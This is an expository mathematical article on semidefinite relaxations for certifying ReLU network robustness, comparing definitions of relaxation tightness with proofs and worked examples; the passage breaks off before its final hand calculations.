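# When a semidefinite relaxation of neural network verification is tight: unique rank-one solutions and equality of optimal values

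## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, not only on those tested. The standard case concerns image classifiers. An image that a network classifies correctly often has neighbours that the network gets wrong, called adversarial examples, which differ from it by amounts too small for a person to notice. If an attack algorithm fails to find one, a better algorithm may still succeed. A verifier tries to show that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the image.

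Exact verification is computationally hard, so many verifiers solve an easier problem that may fail to certify a robust network but never certifies one that isn't robust. A semidefinite relaxation is one such problem, in which the unknown is a matrix. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work analyses. Researchers disagree about whether a relaxation is tight when its optimal value equals that of the exact problem, or only when it also has a unique rank-one solution.

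### The exact problem

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max\{0,x\}$, to every entry. With $x_0$ as the input,

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_kx_k+b_k),\qquad k=0,\dots,L-1,$$

and a last linear step, $W_Lx_L+b_L$, produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

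Suppose the network assigns class $i$ to an image $\hat x$. Pick a wrong class $j$ and subtract its score from the score of class $i$. The difference is the margin, and it is a linear function $c^\top x_L+c_0$ of the last hidden layer. The exact problem is to find the smallest margin that any allowed input can produce:

$$\min\; c^\top x_L+c_0\quad\text{subject to the layer equations and}\quad \|x_0-\hat x\|\le\rho .$$

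If the norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, the allowed inputs form a box, as in Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. If it measures Euclidean distance, they form a ball, as in Chiu and Zhang (2023), *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. A positive minimum means that no allowed input raises the score of class $j$ to that of class $i$. The network is robust at $\hat x$ if the minimum is positive for every wrong class, so verifying a classifier for the ten digits means solving nine such problems per image.

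Two variants of this problem appear in the literature. Raghunathan and colleagues flip the sign of the objective, maximising the wrong score minus the right one and checking whether the maximum is negative. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) instead fixes the misclassification and minimises the size of the perturbation that causes it. Both variants keep the same network constraints.

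### Why nobody expects a fast exact algorithm

The exact problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave an early proof in *Reluplex* (2017). They built a network from a logical formula, using a few ReLUs for each clause, so that the output can reach a target value exactly when some input satisfies every clause.

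A shorter argument uses graphs. In the MaxCut problem one splits the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups, and this is a classic NP-hard problem. Give each vertex $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and give each edge two ReLUs:

$$g(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\{i,j\}}|x_i-x_j| .$$

When every input is 0 or 1, this network counts the edges between the two groups. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger value. Soltanalian (2026) points out in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that $g$ is convex in each coordinate when the others stay fixed, so moving a coordinate to the better of its two endpoints never lowers the value. The network's maximum over the box is therefore the MaxCut number. A verifier that could always decide whether $t+\tfrac12-g(x)$ stays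 positive on the box could decide whether the graph has a cut with more than $t$ edges.

That network has one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses the same pair of ReLUs per edge, with weights on the edges, to show that checking an output threshold stays hard over any input set that contains an open region, including every ball and every box of positive width. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also shows that the brute-force method, which lists every region of input space on which the network is linear and takes time exponential in the input dimension,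 is essentially the best possible if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability holds.

Soltanalian's main theorem concerns networks with independent Gaussian noise added to every weight and bias. It shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network. This suggests that verification is not hard only for networks with precisely aligned weights. However, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, so the theorem does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

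### From the ReLU to a matrix

All the difficulty enters through the ReLU, since everything else in the problem is linear or a simple convex bound. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the observation that $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ holds exactly when

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z(z-x)=0 .$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $x$, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger one. Some papers, including Zhang's, write $z(z-x)\le 0$ instead. For ordinary numbers this is equivalent, because the inequalities make both factors nonnegative, so their product can be at most zero only if it equals zero.

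The next step, lifting, trades the products for new variables. Collect the numbers $1$, $x$ and $z$ in a column $g$ and form the matrix $gg^\top$, whose entries are all the pairwise products. Then give every entry a name:

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}1&x&z\\ x&X&Y\\ z&Y&Z\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $X$ replaces $x^2$, $Y$ replaces $xz$ and $Z$ replaces $z^2$. The quadratic equation becomes $Z=Y$, which is linear in the entries of $G$.

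We require $G$ to be positive semidefinite and to have rank one, so that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ equal the products they stand for. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, written $G\succeq0$, if none of its eigenvalues is negative. Its rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so in a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of a single row. If $G$ has rank one and a 1 in its top left corner, then $X=x^2$, $Y=xz$ and $Z=z^2$. The linear constraints on $G$ then describe the ReLU again, so this is still the original problem in new notation.

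A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Linear constraints and positive semidefiniteness both define convex sets, so the nonconvexity has nowhere to sit except in the rank condition. Take two honest runs of a single ReLU, one with $x=-1$, $z=0$ and one with $x=1$, $z=1$, and average their matrices:

$$\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

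The average is positive semidefinite, has rank two, and satisfies $z\ge0$, $z\ge x$ and $Z=Y$. Its first column pairs the input $x=0$ with the output $z=\tfrac12$, but a ReLU maps $0$ to $0$.

Deleting the rank condition lets such matrices in and leaves a convex problem. For a network with one hidden layer $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ and inputs between bounds $l$ and $u$, the result is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_G\;& c^\top z+c_0\\ \text{subject to}\;& z\ge0,\quad z\ge Wx+b,\quad \mathrm{diag}(Z)=\mathrm{diag}(WY)+b\odot z,\\ & \mathrm{diag}(X)\le(l+u)\odot x-l\odot u,\quad G\succeq0,\quad G_{11}=1,\end{aligned}$$

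where $x$ and $z$ are now vectors, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are blocks of the matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The line about $\mathrm{diag}(X)$ is the input box in quadratic form, since $l\le x\le u$ amounts to $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$ in each coordinate. This is a semidefinite program (SDP), meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints on a positive semidefinite matrix. It is the canonical relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and $G$ is its lifted matrix. Deeper networks put all their layers into one lifted matrix and repeat the ReLU constraints for each layer.

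Chiu and Zhang show in another way that the problem is hard only because of the rank condition. They cap the rank at $r$ and let $r$ grow. At $r=1$ the problem is the exact one. Increasing $r$ cannot raise the minimum, and once $r$ reaches the size of the matrix, the cap has no effect and the problem becomes the canonical relaxation.

After lifting, $Z=Y$ and $Z\le Y$ are different constraints on a matrix, but they give the same optimal value as long as no other constraint limits $Z$ from above. If $Z<Y$ in some feasible matrix, one can raise the diagonal entry $Z$ until the two are equal. This keeps the matrix positive semidefinite and leaves the first column, and therefore the objective, unchanged. The argument fails when another constraint does limit $Z$ from above, as do the bounds on hidden neurons that deep networks need.

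The relaxation is convex, but its lifted matrix is large, with one row for every input coordinate and every neuron. In Chiu and Zhang's example, a classifier for MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) with a single layer of 200 ReLUs, the matrix is 986 by 986. The worst-case running time of a general-purpose solver grows with the sixth power of that dimension. Under mild conditions, the relaxation can still be solved to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. MaxCut values are whole numbers, so if the relaxation were always exact, a sufficiently accurate solution would determine them in polynomial time. Therefore, unless P = NP, the canonical relaxation falls short of the exact value on some networks.

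### Why the relaxed value is a safe bound

Take any allowed input and run the network on it. List the number 1, the input and all the activations in a column $v$, and form $vv^\top$. This matrix is positive semidefinite, it satisfies every constraint of the relaxation because the run satisfies every constraint of the exact problem, and its objective equals the margin of that run. So every run of the network appears among the matrices over which the relaxation minimises, and

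$$\text{relaxed minimum}\;\le\;\text{exact minimum}.$$

The relaxation gap is the difference between the exact minimum and the relaxed minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is the exact one, and the network is robust against that wrong class. This argument requires any extra bounds on hidden neurons to hold for every allowed input. Raghunathan and colleagues guarantee this by computing their bounds with interval arithmetic, which pushes the ranges of possible values forward layer by layer.

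The optimal value is the smallest objective value that any feasible matrix attains, and an optimal solution is a matrix that attains it. There may be many optimal solutions. The robustness proof uses only the optimal value, not the rank or any other property of an optimal solution.

A valid lower bound does not require the solver to finish. Every SDP has a dual problem, whose unknowns are multipliers, one for each constraint, that combine the constraints into a proof that no feasible matrix has an objective value below a certain number. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual constraints give a valid lower bound, and solving the dual means finding the best one. When strong duality holds, the best dual bound equals the relaxed minimum. A standard way to guarantee strong duality is to show that both problems are strictly feasible, which for the relaxation means that some feasible matrix has only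 positive eigenvalues. When Ueda and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 20 neurons per layer, strict feasibility nearly disappeared at ten or more layers, and the solver often failed to finish even with 512-bit arithmetic. The inequality above holds for every network, but its left-hand side can be hard to compute reliably for a deep one.

### The vector picture

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. For one ReLU, these are three vectors $\mathbf e$, $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf z$, with $\|\mathbf e\|=1$, $X=\|\mathbf x\|^2$, $Y=\langle\mathbf x,\mathbf z\rangle$ and $Z=\|\mathbf z\|^2$. The scalars $x$ and $z$ in the first column of $G$ are the coordinates of $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf z$ along $\mathbf e$. The rank of $G$ is the dimension of the space that the vectors span, so rank one means that they all lie on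 one line. The relaxation drops the rank-one condition, so $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf z$ need not lie on the line through $\mathbf e$.

How far $\mathbf z$ can swing depends on the ReLU constraints. In Zhang's form the quadratic one says $\|\mathbf z\|^2\le\langle\mathbf z,\mathbf x\rangle$, and completing the square turns it into

$$\left\|\mathbf z-\tfrac12\mathbf x\right\|\le\tfrac12\|\mathbf x\| .$$

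So $\mathbf z$ lies in a ball centred at $\mathbf x/2$, with the origin and $\mathbf x$ on its surface. The two linear constraints restrict $\mathbf z$ to the spherical cap where the coordinate along $\mathbf e$ is at least $\max\{0,x\}$. If the equation replaces the inequality, $\mathbf z$ must lie on the cap's curved surface, whose cross-section in the plane of $\mathbf e$ and $\mathbf x$ is an arc.

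The highest point of the cap lies straight above the centre of the ball, at a distance of one radius. For a given input coordinate $x$, then, the relaxed output of a single neuron can be anything in the range

$$\max\{0,x\}\;\le\; z\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(x+\|\mathbf x\|\big).$$

The ReLU equals $\tfrac12(x+|x|)$. The upper limit is the same formula with the length of the vector $\mathbf x$ in place of $|x|$, the absolute value of its coordinate. When $\mathbf x$ lies along $\mathbf e$, the two are equal and the cap shrinks to a single point, the correct output. Otherwise, the length exceeds $|x|$ and the relaxation can overestimate the neuron's output.

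Keeping $\mathbf x$ short therefore tightens the relaxation. The input bounds do this in the first layer by capping $\|\mathbf x\|^2$ at $(l+u)x-lu$. Since the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, similar bounds on the hidden neurons do the same in deeper layers. Raghunathan and colleagues report that without the hidden-neuron bounds the relaxation failed to certify more than 90 per cent of test images, and later authors have added further constraints.

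For a single neuron, the linear programming relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP. This older method, which needs less computation, replaces the ReLU by the triangle around its graph. The advantage of the SDP appears when several neurons share inputs. The linear program relaxes each neuron separately, whereas the SDP places all the vectors in one common space, so tilting an input vector to change one neuron's output constrains the outputs of the others. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on a network with $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$, $m$ hidden neurons and random weights of $\pm1$, where the goal was to maximise the sum of the hidden outputs. The linear program gives an upper bound of at least $\tfrac12md$, while with high probability the SDP gives at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$.

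### A correct verdict from an inexact bound

A verifier reports that a network is robust if the relaxed minimum is positive, and undetermined otherwise. This verdict does not establish whether the relaxed minimum equals the true worst-case value, and the two values can differ even for a single neuron.

Let $x$ range over $[-1,3]$, let $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the margin be $t+\tfrac34x-z$ for some constant $t$. The margin is smallest at both ends of the interval, where it equals $t-\tfrac34$. In the relaxation, the input bound gives $\|\mathbf x\|^2\le2x+3$, so $z$ can be as large as $\tfrac12(x+\sqrt{2x+3})$. Substituting this and minimising over $x$ gives $x=\tfrac12$, $z=\tfrac54$ and a relaxed minimum of $t-\tfrac78$. The relaxation gap is therefore $\tfrac18$ for every $t$. The optimal matrix has rank two. At the input in its first column, $x=\tfrac12$, the real neuron outputs $\tfrac12$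 and the real margin is $t-\tfrac18$, well above the true minimum of $t-\tfrac34$.

| $t$ | exact minimum | relaxed minimum | verdict | truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | robust | robust |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.075 | undetermined | robust |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.375 | undetermined | not robust |

The relaxation is equally loose in all three rows. In the first, the verdict is still correct because the true margin is larger than the gap. In the second, the network is robust, but the looseness prevents the verifier from proving it. The relaxed value has the same sign in the second and third rows, so the sign alone cannot distinguish a robust network from a vulnerable one.

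A conservative certificate supplies only a bound, so when the bound is poor, either the certificate or the network may be at fault. Zhang calls a certificate "exact" if it removes this doubt by also supplying a perturbation that attains the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues faced this doubt with a four-layer network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. A gradient-based attack fooled the network on 9 per cent of a thousand MNIST test images, and the relaxation failed to certify 18 per cent. For the remaining 9 per cent, they had neither an adversarial example nor a proof that none existed. Those images seem to have been close calls. The smallest margin that the attack could reach averaged 1.2 on the images without a certificate and 4.5 on the images with one, which is roughly what one would expect from a bound whose gap matters only when the true margin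 is small.

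## Definitions of tightness and how they are related

Authors disagree about when to call a relaxation tight. Some require the relaxation gap to be zero, some also require the optimal lifted matrix to be unique and have rank one, and others require only a small enough gap.

### What different authors mean by "tight"

Zhang gives the strictest definition, unique rank-one tightness. He calls the relaxation tight if it has a unique solution $G^\star$ and that solution has rank one. It then factors as $G^\star=gg^\top$, where the entries of $g$ are the number 1, an optimal input and the outputs of the neurons on that input. In a footnote, Zhang excludes relaxations that have a rank-one solution among several solutions, because an algorithm usually cannot find the rank-one solution in polynomial time.

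Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, require only that the optimal values be equal. They study DeepSDP, an SDP verifier related to the canonical relaxation, but their definition covers any quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), a problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints. The exact problem is a QCQP once the ReLU is written in quadratic form. Let $\theta$ be the optimal value of the QCQP and $\zeta$ that of its SDP relaxation. Azuma and colleagues call the relaxation tight, or exact, if $\theta=\zeta$, which is value tightness. They note the well-known fact that this holds if and only if the relaxation has a rank-one solution, which need not be unique.

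Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, also mean equality of values. They bound the function $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x$ from below over a Euclidean ball, and they prove that their relaxation is "exactly tight" when the ball is centred at zero. The relaxation in that theorem is a dual problem, so it contains no lifted matrix whose rank one could check. The theorem still settles the gap of the matrix problem, because

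$$\text{dual maximum}\;\le\;\text{relaxed minimum}\;\le\;\text{exact minimum},$$

and if the two ends are equal, the middle must equal them too. The reverse inference needs strong duality. Azuma and colleagues have to deal with this, since DeepSDP is itself the dual of a matrix relaxation. They use a sufficient condition: if the matrix problem and its dual both have optimal solutions, and the dual's optimal solutions form a bounded set, then the two optimal values agree.

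In a third usage, tightness is a matter of degree. In *(DNN)²* (2026), Hanna Zhang, Papalia and colleagues call a relaxation tight "to the extent that its optimal value approaches" the true optimum. (The 2020 paper is by Richard Zhang.) In their experiments, they count a bound as tight if it is within $10^{-4}$ of the value from an exact mixed-integer solver. The comparative "tighter" belongs to this usage, as when Chiu and colleagues prove that their bound can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than an older one. Some tolerance is unavoidable because solvers return rounded numbers. But multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies the gap by ten without changing any classification, so a fixed absolute tolerance means little unless one knows how large the margins are.

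These definitions are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues write that when the relaxation is exact, "the minimizer" has a low-rank factorisation whose factor solves the original problem. This is too strong if "exact" means only that the optimal values are equal. Equality guarantees at most that some minimiser has such a factorisation, and others may not.

### How the conditions are related

Three conditions are in play:

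1. **Uniqueness.** The relaxation has exactly one optimal matrix, and that matrix has rank one.
2. **Existence.** At least one optimal matrix has rank one.
3. **Equal values.** The relaxed minimum $\zeta$ equals the exact minimum $\theta$.

The proofs all use the fact that the rank-one feasible matrices are exactly the matrices $vv^\top$ where $v$ is a run of the network, and that the objective value at $vv^\top$ is the margin of that run.

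Uniqueness implies existence, since the only optimal matrix has rank one.

The existence of a rank-one optimal solution implies that the relaxed and exact minimums are equal. Suppose that $vv^\top$ is optimal for the relaxation. Then $v$ is a run whose margin is the relaxed minimum $\zeta$, so the exact minimum $\theta$ is at most $\zeta$. Since the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the exact one, $\theta$ is also at least $\zeta$. So $\theta=\zeta$, and $v$ attains it.

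If the exact problem attains its optimum and the two optimal values are equal, then the relaxation has a rank-one optimal solution. Suppose that $\theta=\zeta$ and that some run $v$ has margin $\theta$. The rank-one matrix $vv^\top$ is feasible for the relaxation, with objective value $\theta=\zeta$. No feasible matrix has a lower value, so $vv^\top$ is optimal.

That last argument starts from a run with margin exactly $\theta$, and a general QCQP need not have a point that attains its optimal value. Consider minimising $x$ subject to $xy=1$ and $x\ge0$. One can bring $x$ as close to 0 as one likes by making $y$ large, but $x=0$ is impossible. The optimal value is therefore 0 only as an infimum, a limit that no feasible point reaches. The relaxation does reach it. Its matrix has a free entry for $x^2$, a free entry for $y^2$ and the number 1 in place of $xy$, so

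$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

is feasible with $x=0$. The two values agree, but no optimal matrix has rank one, since such a matrix would give a pair with $x=0$ and $xy=1$. The "if and only if" of Azuma and colleagues comes without an attainment condition, so it isn't quite true for every QCQP.

This makes no difference for the exact verification problem. A box or a ball is closed and bounded and the network is continuous, so some allowed input attains the smallest margin. The variant that minimises the size of the perturbation also attains its minimum, because the misclassified inputs form a closed set, and a nonempty closed set has a point nearest to the image.

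*On the tightness of SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (Wang and Kılınç-Karzan, 2019) defines the optimal value as an infimum and makes an assumption that guarantees the infimum is attained. It assumes that a feasible point exists and that adding some multiples of the constraints to the objective, nonnegative for the inequalities, gives a sum whose quadratic part is positive definite. This sum never exceeds the objective at feasible points, and it grows without limit in every direction. Feasible points with nearly optimal values therefore stay in a bounded region, and some feasible point attains the infimum. The problem with $xy=1$ fails the assumption, because its only quadratic term is $xy$ and no multiple of $xy$ is positive definite. A ReLU on a bounded interval satisfies it, because adding the quadratic parts of the input bound and the ReLU equation gives $x^2+z(z-x)$, which is positive definite.

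Neither the existence of a rank-one solution nor equality of the optimal values implies that the solution is unique. Suppose the values agree and two different runs $v$ and $w$ both have the smallest margin. Then $vv^\top$ and $ww^\top$ are both optimal. Their average is also optimal because the objective and constraints are linear and the average of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. The average has rank two because $v$ and $w$ both start with a 1 and differ elsewhere, so neither is a multiple of the other.

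If every optimal matrix has rank one, the same averaging argument shows that there is at most one, because the average of two different ones would be an optimal matrix of rank two. So a relaxation that has an optimal matrix satisfies Zhang's definition exactly when all of its optimal matrices have rank one. For a network with a bounded input set, value tightness requires only that some optimal matrix has rank one.

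Zhang's requirement therefore depends partly on the network, not just on the relaxation. If two inputs tie for the worst margin, adding valid constraints cannot satisfy the requirement, because every convex relaxation that admits all the network's runs also admits the average of the two. A single optimal input is not sufficient, though. A two-neuron network that computes $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ has its smallest output only at $x=0$, but the canonical relaxation also attains that value at a rank-two matrix with $x=0$ and $X=1$.

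### Existence and uniqueness in the vector picture

In the vector picture, a lifted matrix has rank one exactly when all its vectors are collinear with the unit vector $\mathbf e$. Theorem A.2 of Zhang restates his definition of tightness in these terms. The relaxation has a unique solution of rank one if and only if, in every optimal list of vectors, all the vectors are collinear with $\mathbf e$.

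The main step of the proof is the averaging argument again. Suppose two different solutions both lie on the line through $\mathbf e$, with coordinates $x_j$ and $x_j'$. Take a unit vector $\mathbf f$ perpendicular to $\mathbf e$ and define

$$\mathbf v_j=\tfrac12(x_j+x_j')\,\mathbf e+\tfrac12(x_j-x_j')\,\mathbf f .$$

The inner product of $\mathbf v_j$ and $\mathbf v_k$ is $\tfrac12(x_jx_k+x_j'x_k')$, the average of the products from the two solutions, so the new list is also optimal. Its vector $\mathbf v_j$ lies off the line whenever $x_j\ne x_j'$. Therefore, if every optimal list lies on the line, there is at most one solution.

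For a ReLU network, Zhang only has to check whether the input vectors lie along $\mathbf e$, because if they do, so do the outputs of every layer.

Azuma and colleagues use the vector picture for a different claim. Their Lemma 2.3 states that the relaxation has a rank-one solution if and only if the vector problem has an optimal solution whose vectors are all collinear with $\mathbf e$. They prove it by citing Zhang's Theorem A.2, but that theorem is about all optimal lists, while the lemma requires only one to be collinear. If some optimal lists are collinear and others aren't, Theorem A.2 implies only that the relaxation has no unique rank-one solution, not that a rank-one solution exists.

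To prove the lemma, suppose first that an optimal list has $\mathbf u_i=x_i\mathbf e$. Then $\langle\mathbf e,\mathbf u_i\rangle=x_i$ and $\langle\mathbf u_i,\mathbf u_j\rangle=x_ix_j$, so the corresponding matrix has rank one. Conversely, if an optimal matrix has rank one and first column $(1,x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the vectors $\mathbf u_i=x_i\mathbf e$ have the same inner products. Both constructions preserve the objective value and optimality, because every feasible list gives a feasible matrix and every feasible matrix comes from some list. The latter requires vectors with as many coordinates as the matrix has rows. With only one coordinate, every vector would be collinear with $\mathbf e$ and the test would always succeed.

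The two halves of Zhang's proof also begin with these two constructions, before he turns to uniqueness. The lemma therefore holds despite the mistaken citation. The mistake still matters for identifying which kind of tightness a theorem establishes, because a result that relies on the lemma alone gives value tightness and does not rule out additional solutions of higher rank.

### One objective or every objective

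For a given image, the verification problems for different wrong classes share a network and an input set and differ only in the objective. Value tightness is defined for a single objective, so the relaxation can be tight for one wrong class and loose for another. *Invariants of SDP exactness in quadratic programming* (2022) fixes the constraints and studies the set of all objectives for which the relaxation is exact, which it calls the SDP exact region.

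The single neuron on $[-1,3]$ shows that the relaxation gap depends on the margin. With margin $t+\tfrac34x-z$, the gap was $\tfrac18$. With margin $t-z$, the worst case is the largest output. The relaxed output is at most $\tfrac12(x+\sqrt{2x+3})$, which increases with $x$ and equals 3 at $x=3$. The real neuron also outputs 3 there, so the gap is zero.

The literature on general QCQPs has a separate name for exactness that goes beyond the optimal value. *A Geometric View of SDP Exactness in QCQPs and its Applications* (2020) calls value tightness *objective value exactness* and contrasts it with *convex hull exactness*. The latter concerns the epigraph, which is the set of all points on or above the graph of the objective over the feasible set. Write $\mathcal D$ for the epigraph of the exact problem and $\mathcal D_{\mathrm{SDP}}$ for that of the relaxation, projected onto the original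 variables. As Wang and Kılınç-Karzan note, $\mathcal D_{\mathrm{SDP}}$ always contains the convex hull of $\mathcal D$, the smallest convex set around it. Convex hull exactness means that the two are equal:

$$\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal D)=\mathcal D_{\mathrm{SDP}} .$$

It implies value tightness, because minimising height over a set gives the same result as minimising it over the set's convex hull.

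For a general QCQP, this condition still depends on the objective, since the epigraph does. For network verification it doesn't, because a margin is linear. Let $F$ be the set of all runs and $F_{\mathrm{SDP}}$ the set of first columns of feasible lifted matrices. When the objective is linear, the convex hull of the epigraph over $F$ is just the epigraph over $\mathrm{conv}(F)$, and the condition reduces to

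$$\mathrm{conv}(F)=F_{\mathrm{SDP}} .$$

This equation does not involve the objective. If it holds, the relaxation gives the exact value for every linear function of the network's variables. If it fails, some first column lies outside $\mathrm{conv}(F)$. Because $\mathrm{conv}(F)$ is closed, a hyperplane separates it from that column, and taking a suitably signed normal to the hyperplane as the objective gives a positive gap. So in verification, convex hull exactness is equivalent to value tightness for all linear objectives, including functions of the inputs and hidden neurons that no verifier would need to minimise.

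For one neuron, $F$ is the graph of the ReLU over an interval, and its convex hull is the triangle of the linear programming relaxation. On $[-1,3]$, the top edge of the triangle is $z=\tfrac34(x+1)$. At $x=\tfrac12$, this edge has height $\tfrac98$ and the SDP allows outputs up to $\tfrac54$, so the gap is $\tfrac18$. On the symmetric interval $[-1,1]$, the SDP's upper limit is $\tfrac12(x+1)$, which is the top edge of the triangle, so convex hull exactness holds.

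Convex hull exactness and unique rank-one tightness do not imply each other. On $[-1,1]$, the margin $t+\tfrac12x-z$ is constant along the top edge of the triangle, so the inputs $-1$ and $1$ tie for the worst case. The solution is therefore not unique and Zhang's definition fails, even though the relaxation is exact for every linear objective. On $[-1,3]$ with margin $t-z$, only $x=3$ gives the largest relaxed output, and the input bound $X\le2x+3$ then forces $X=9=x^2$. The optimal matrix is unique and has rank one, but the relaxation with the same constraints is not exact for another objective.

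A still stronger property applies to all quadratic objectives. A cone of positive semidefinite matrices is *rank-one generated* if it is the convex hull of its rank-one members. *A Geometric View of SDP Exactness in QCQPs and its Applications* compares this property to integrality in linear programming and notes that it implies both objective value exactness and convex hull exactness. For a network with bounded inputs, the property would make every feasible lifted matrix an average of runs. Even the neuron on $[-1,1]$ lacks it. The matrix with $X=1$ and $x=z=Y=Z=0$ is feasible but is not an average of runs. Since $z$ is never negative in a run, it can average to zero only if every run has $z=0$ and hence $x\le0$. Since $x$ also averages to zero, every run must have $x=0$, which contradicts $X=1$.

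Margins are linear, so verification does not need exactness for all quadratic objectives. This requirement can also be too strong in other applications. *Extending Exact Convex Relaxations of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) assumes exactness only for one fixed objective, and only when the relaxation is solvable. It calls this assumption considerably weaker than exactness for any quadratic objective, and notes that a theorem with the stronger requirement does not cover even convex QCQPs.

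### What each definition guarantees

The entries below assume that the input set is closed and bounded. The exact problem then attains its minimum, and value tightness holds if and only if the relaxation has a rank-one solution.

| Definition | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unique rank-one tightness (Zhang) | Zero gap for one objective; the only optimal matrix contains the only worst-case input | Whether the gap is zero for other objectives |
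| Value tightness (Azuma and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues) | Zero gap for one objective; some optimal matrix contains a worst-case input | Whether other optimal matrices have higher rank, and which one a solver returns |
| Graded tightness (Zhang and colleagues) | A bound within a stated distance of the exact value | Whether the gap is zero; the rank of any optimal matrix |
| Convex hull exactness (Wang and Kılınç-Karzan) | Zero gap for every linear objective | Whether the optimal matrix for a given objective is unique |

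## How a high-rank solution can give the exact value

When the relaxation gap is zero, every worst-case input supplies a rank-one optimal matrix, but the optimal set often contains other matrices. A solver may return one of those, and its rank then doesn't show whether the bound is exact. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) argues this against Zhang's definition of tightness. Brown and colleagues call rank one sufficient but not necessary for exactness, and they propose a looser definition that accepts exact solutions of higher rank. Their remark concerns the rank of the matrix a solver has found, not whether a rank-one solution exists.

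A proposition in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) does not distinguish between having a rank-one solution and giving the exact optimal value. It lets $P^*$ be any solution of the relaxation and calls the relaxation "exact, meaning that rank$(P^*)=1$". If the relaxation has both rank-one and higher-rank solutions, this wording makes it exact for some choices of $P^*$ and inexact for others, although the optimal value is the same for all of them.

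### Averages of worst-case runs

The averaging argument for two tied runs extends to any number of them. Suppose the gap is zero and the runs $v_1,\dots,v_k$ all have the smallest margin. Then, for any positive weights $t_1,\dots,t_k$ that add up to one, the relaxation has the optimal matrix

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^k t_i\,v_iv_i^\top .$$

To find the rank of $G$, take any vector $w$ and compute

$$w^\top Gw=\sum_{i=1}^k t_i\,(v_i^\top w)^2 .$$

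This is zero only if $w$ is perpendicular to every $v_i$, so the rank of $G$ is the number of linearly independent vectors among the runs.

The solution can have very high rank even when the relaxation gives the exact value. Suppose a single ReLU takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs and outputs zero on some open region of the allowed images. Its smallest output is 0, and the relaxed minimum is also 0 because of the constraint $z\ge0$. If we choose 785 images from that region in general position, the average of their lifted matrices is also an optimal solution, and it has rank 785 with only 786 rows.

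The first column of $G$ is the weighted average of the runs, $\sum_i t_iv_i$. It gives the right objective value because the margin is a linear function of the last layer's activations. But the activations are not a linear function of the input, so running the network on the average input may not produce the average activations. The extracted input is allowed, since a box or a ball contains every average of its points, but it may not be a worst-case input.

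Averages of worst-case runs account for some high-rank optimal matrices, but not always all of them. They give a nearly complete account of the optimal solutions when verification is written as a completely positive program, as Brown and colleagues do. This program requires the lifted matrix to be a sum of terms $vv^\top$ whose vectors $v$ have no negative entries. It has the exact value but is intractable. Their Theorem 4.1 states that in any optimal solution of the program, the vector of neuron values is an average of optimal solutions to the exact problem. This is not guaranteed for the semidefinite relaxation.

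The examples below are hand calculations, not results from the literature. They use only the ReLU constraints and the quadratic form of the input interval. For one neuron on $[l,u]$ these are

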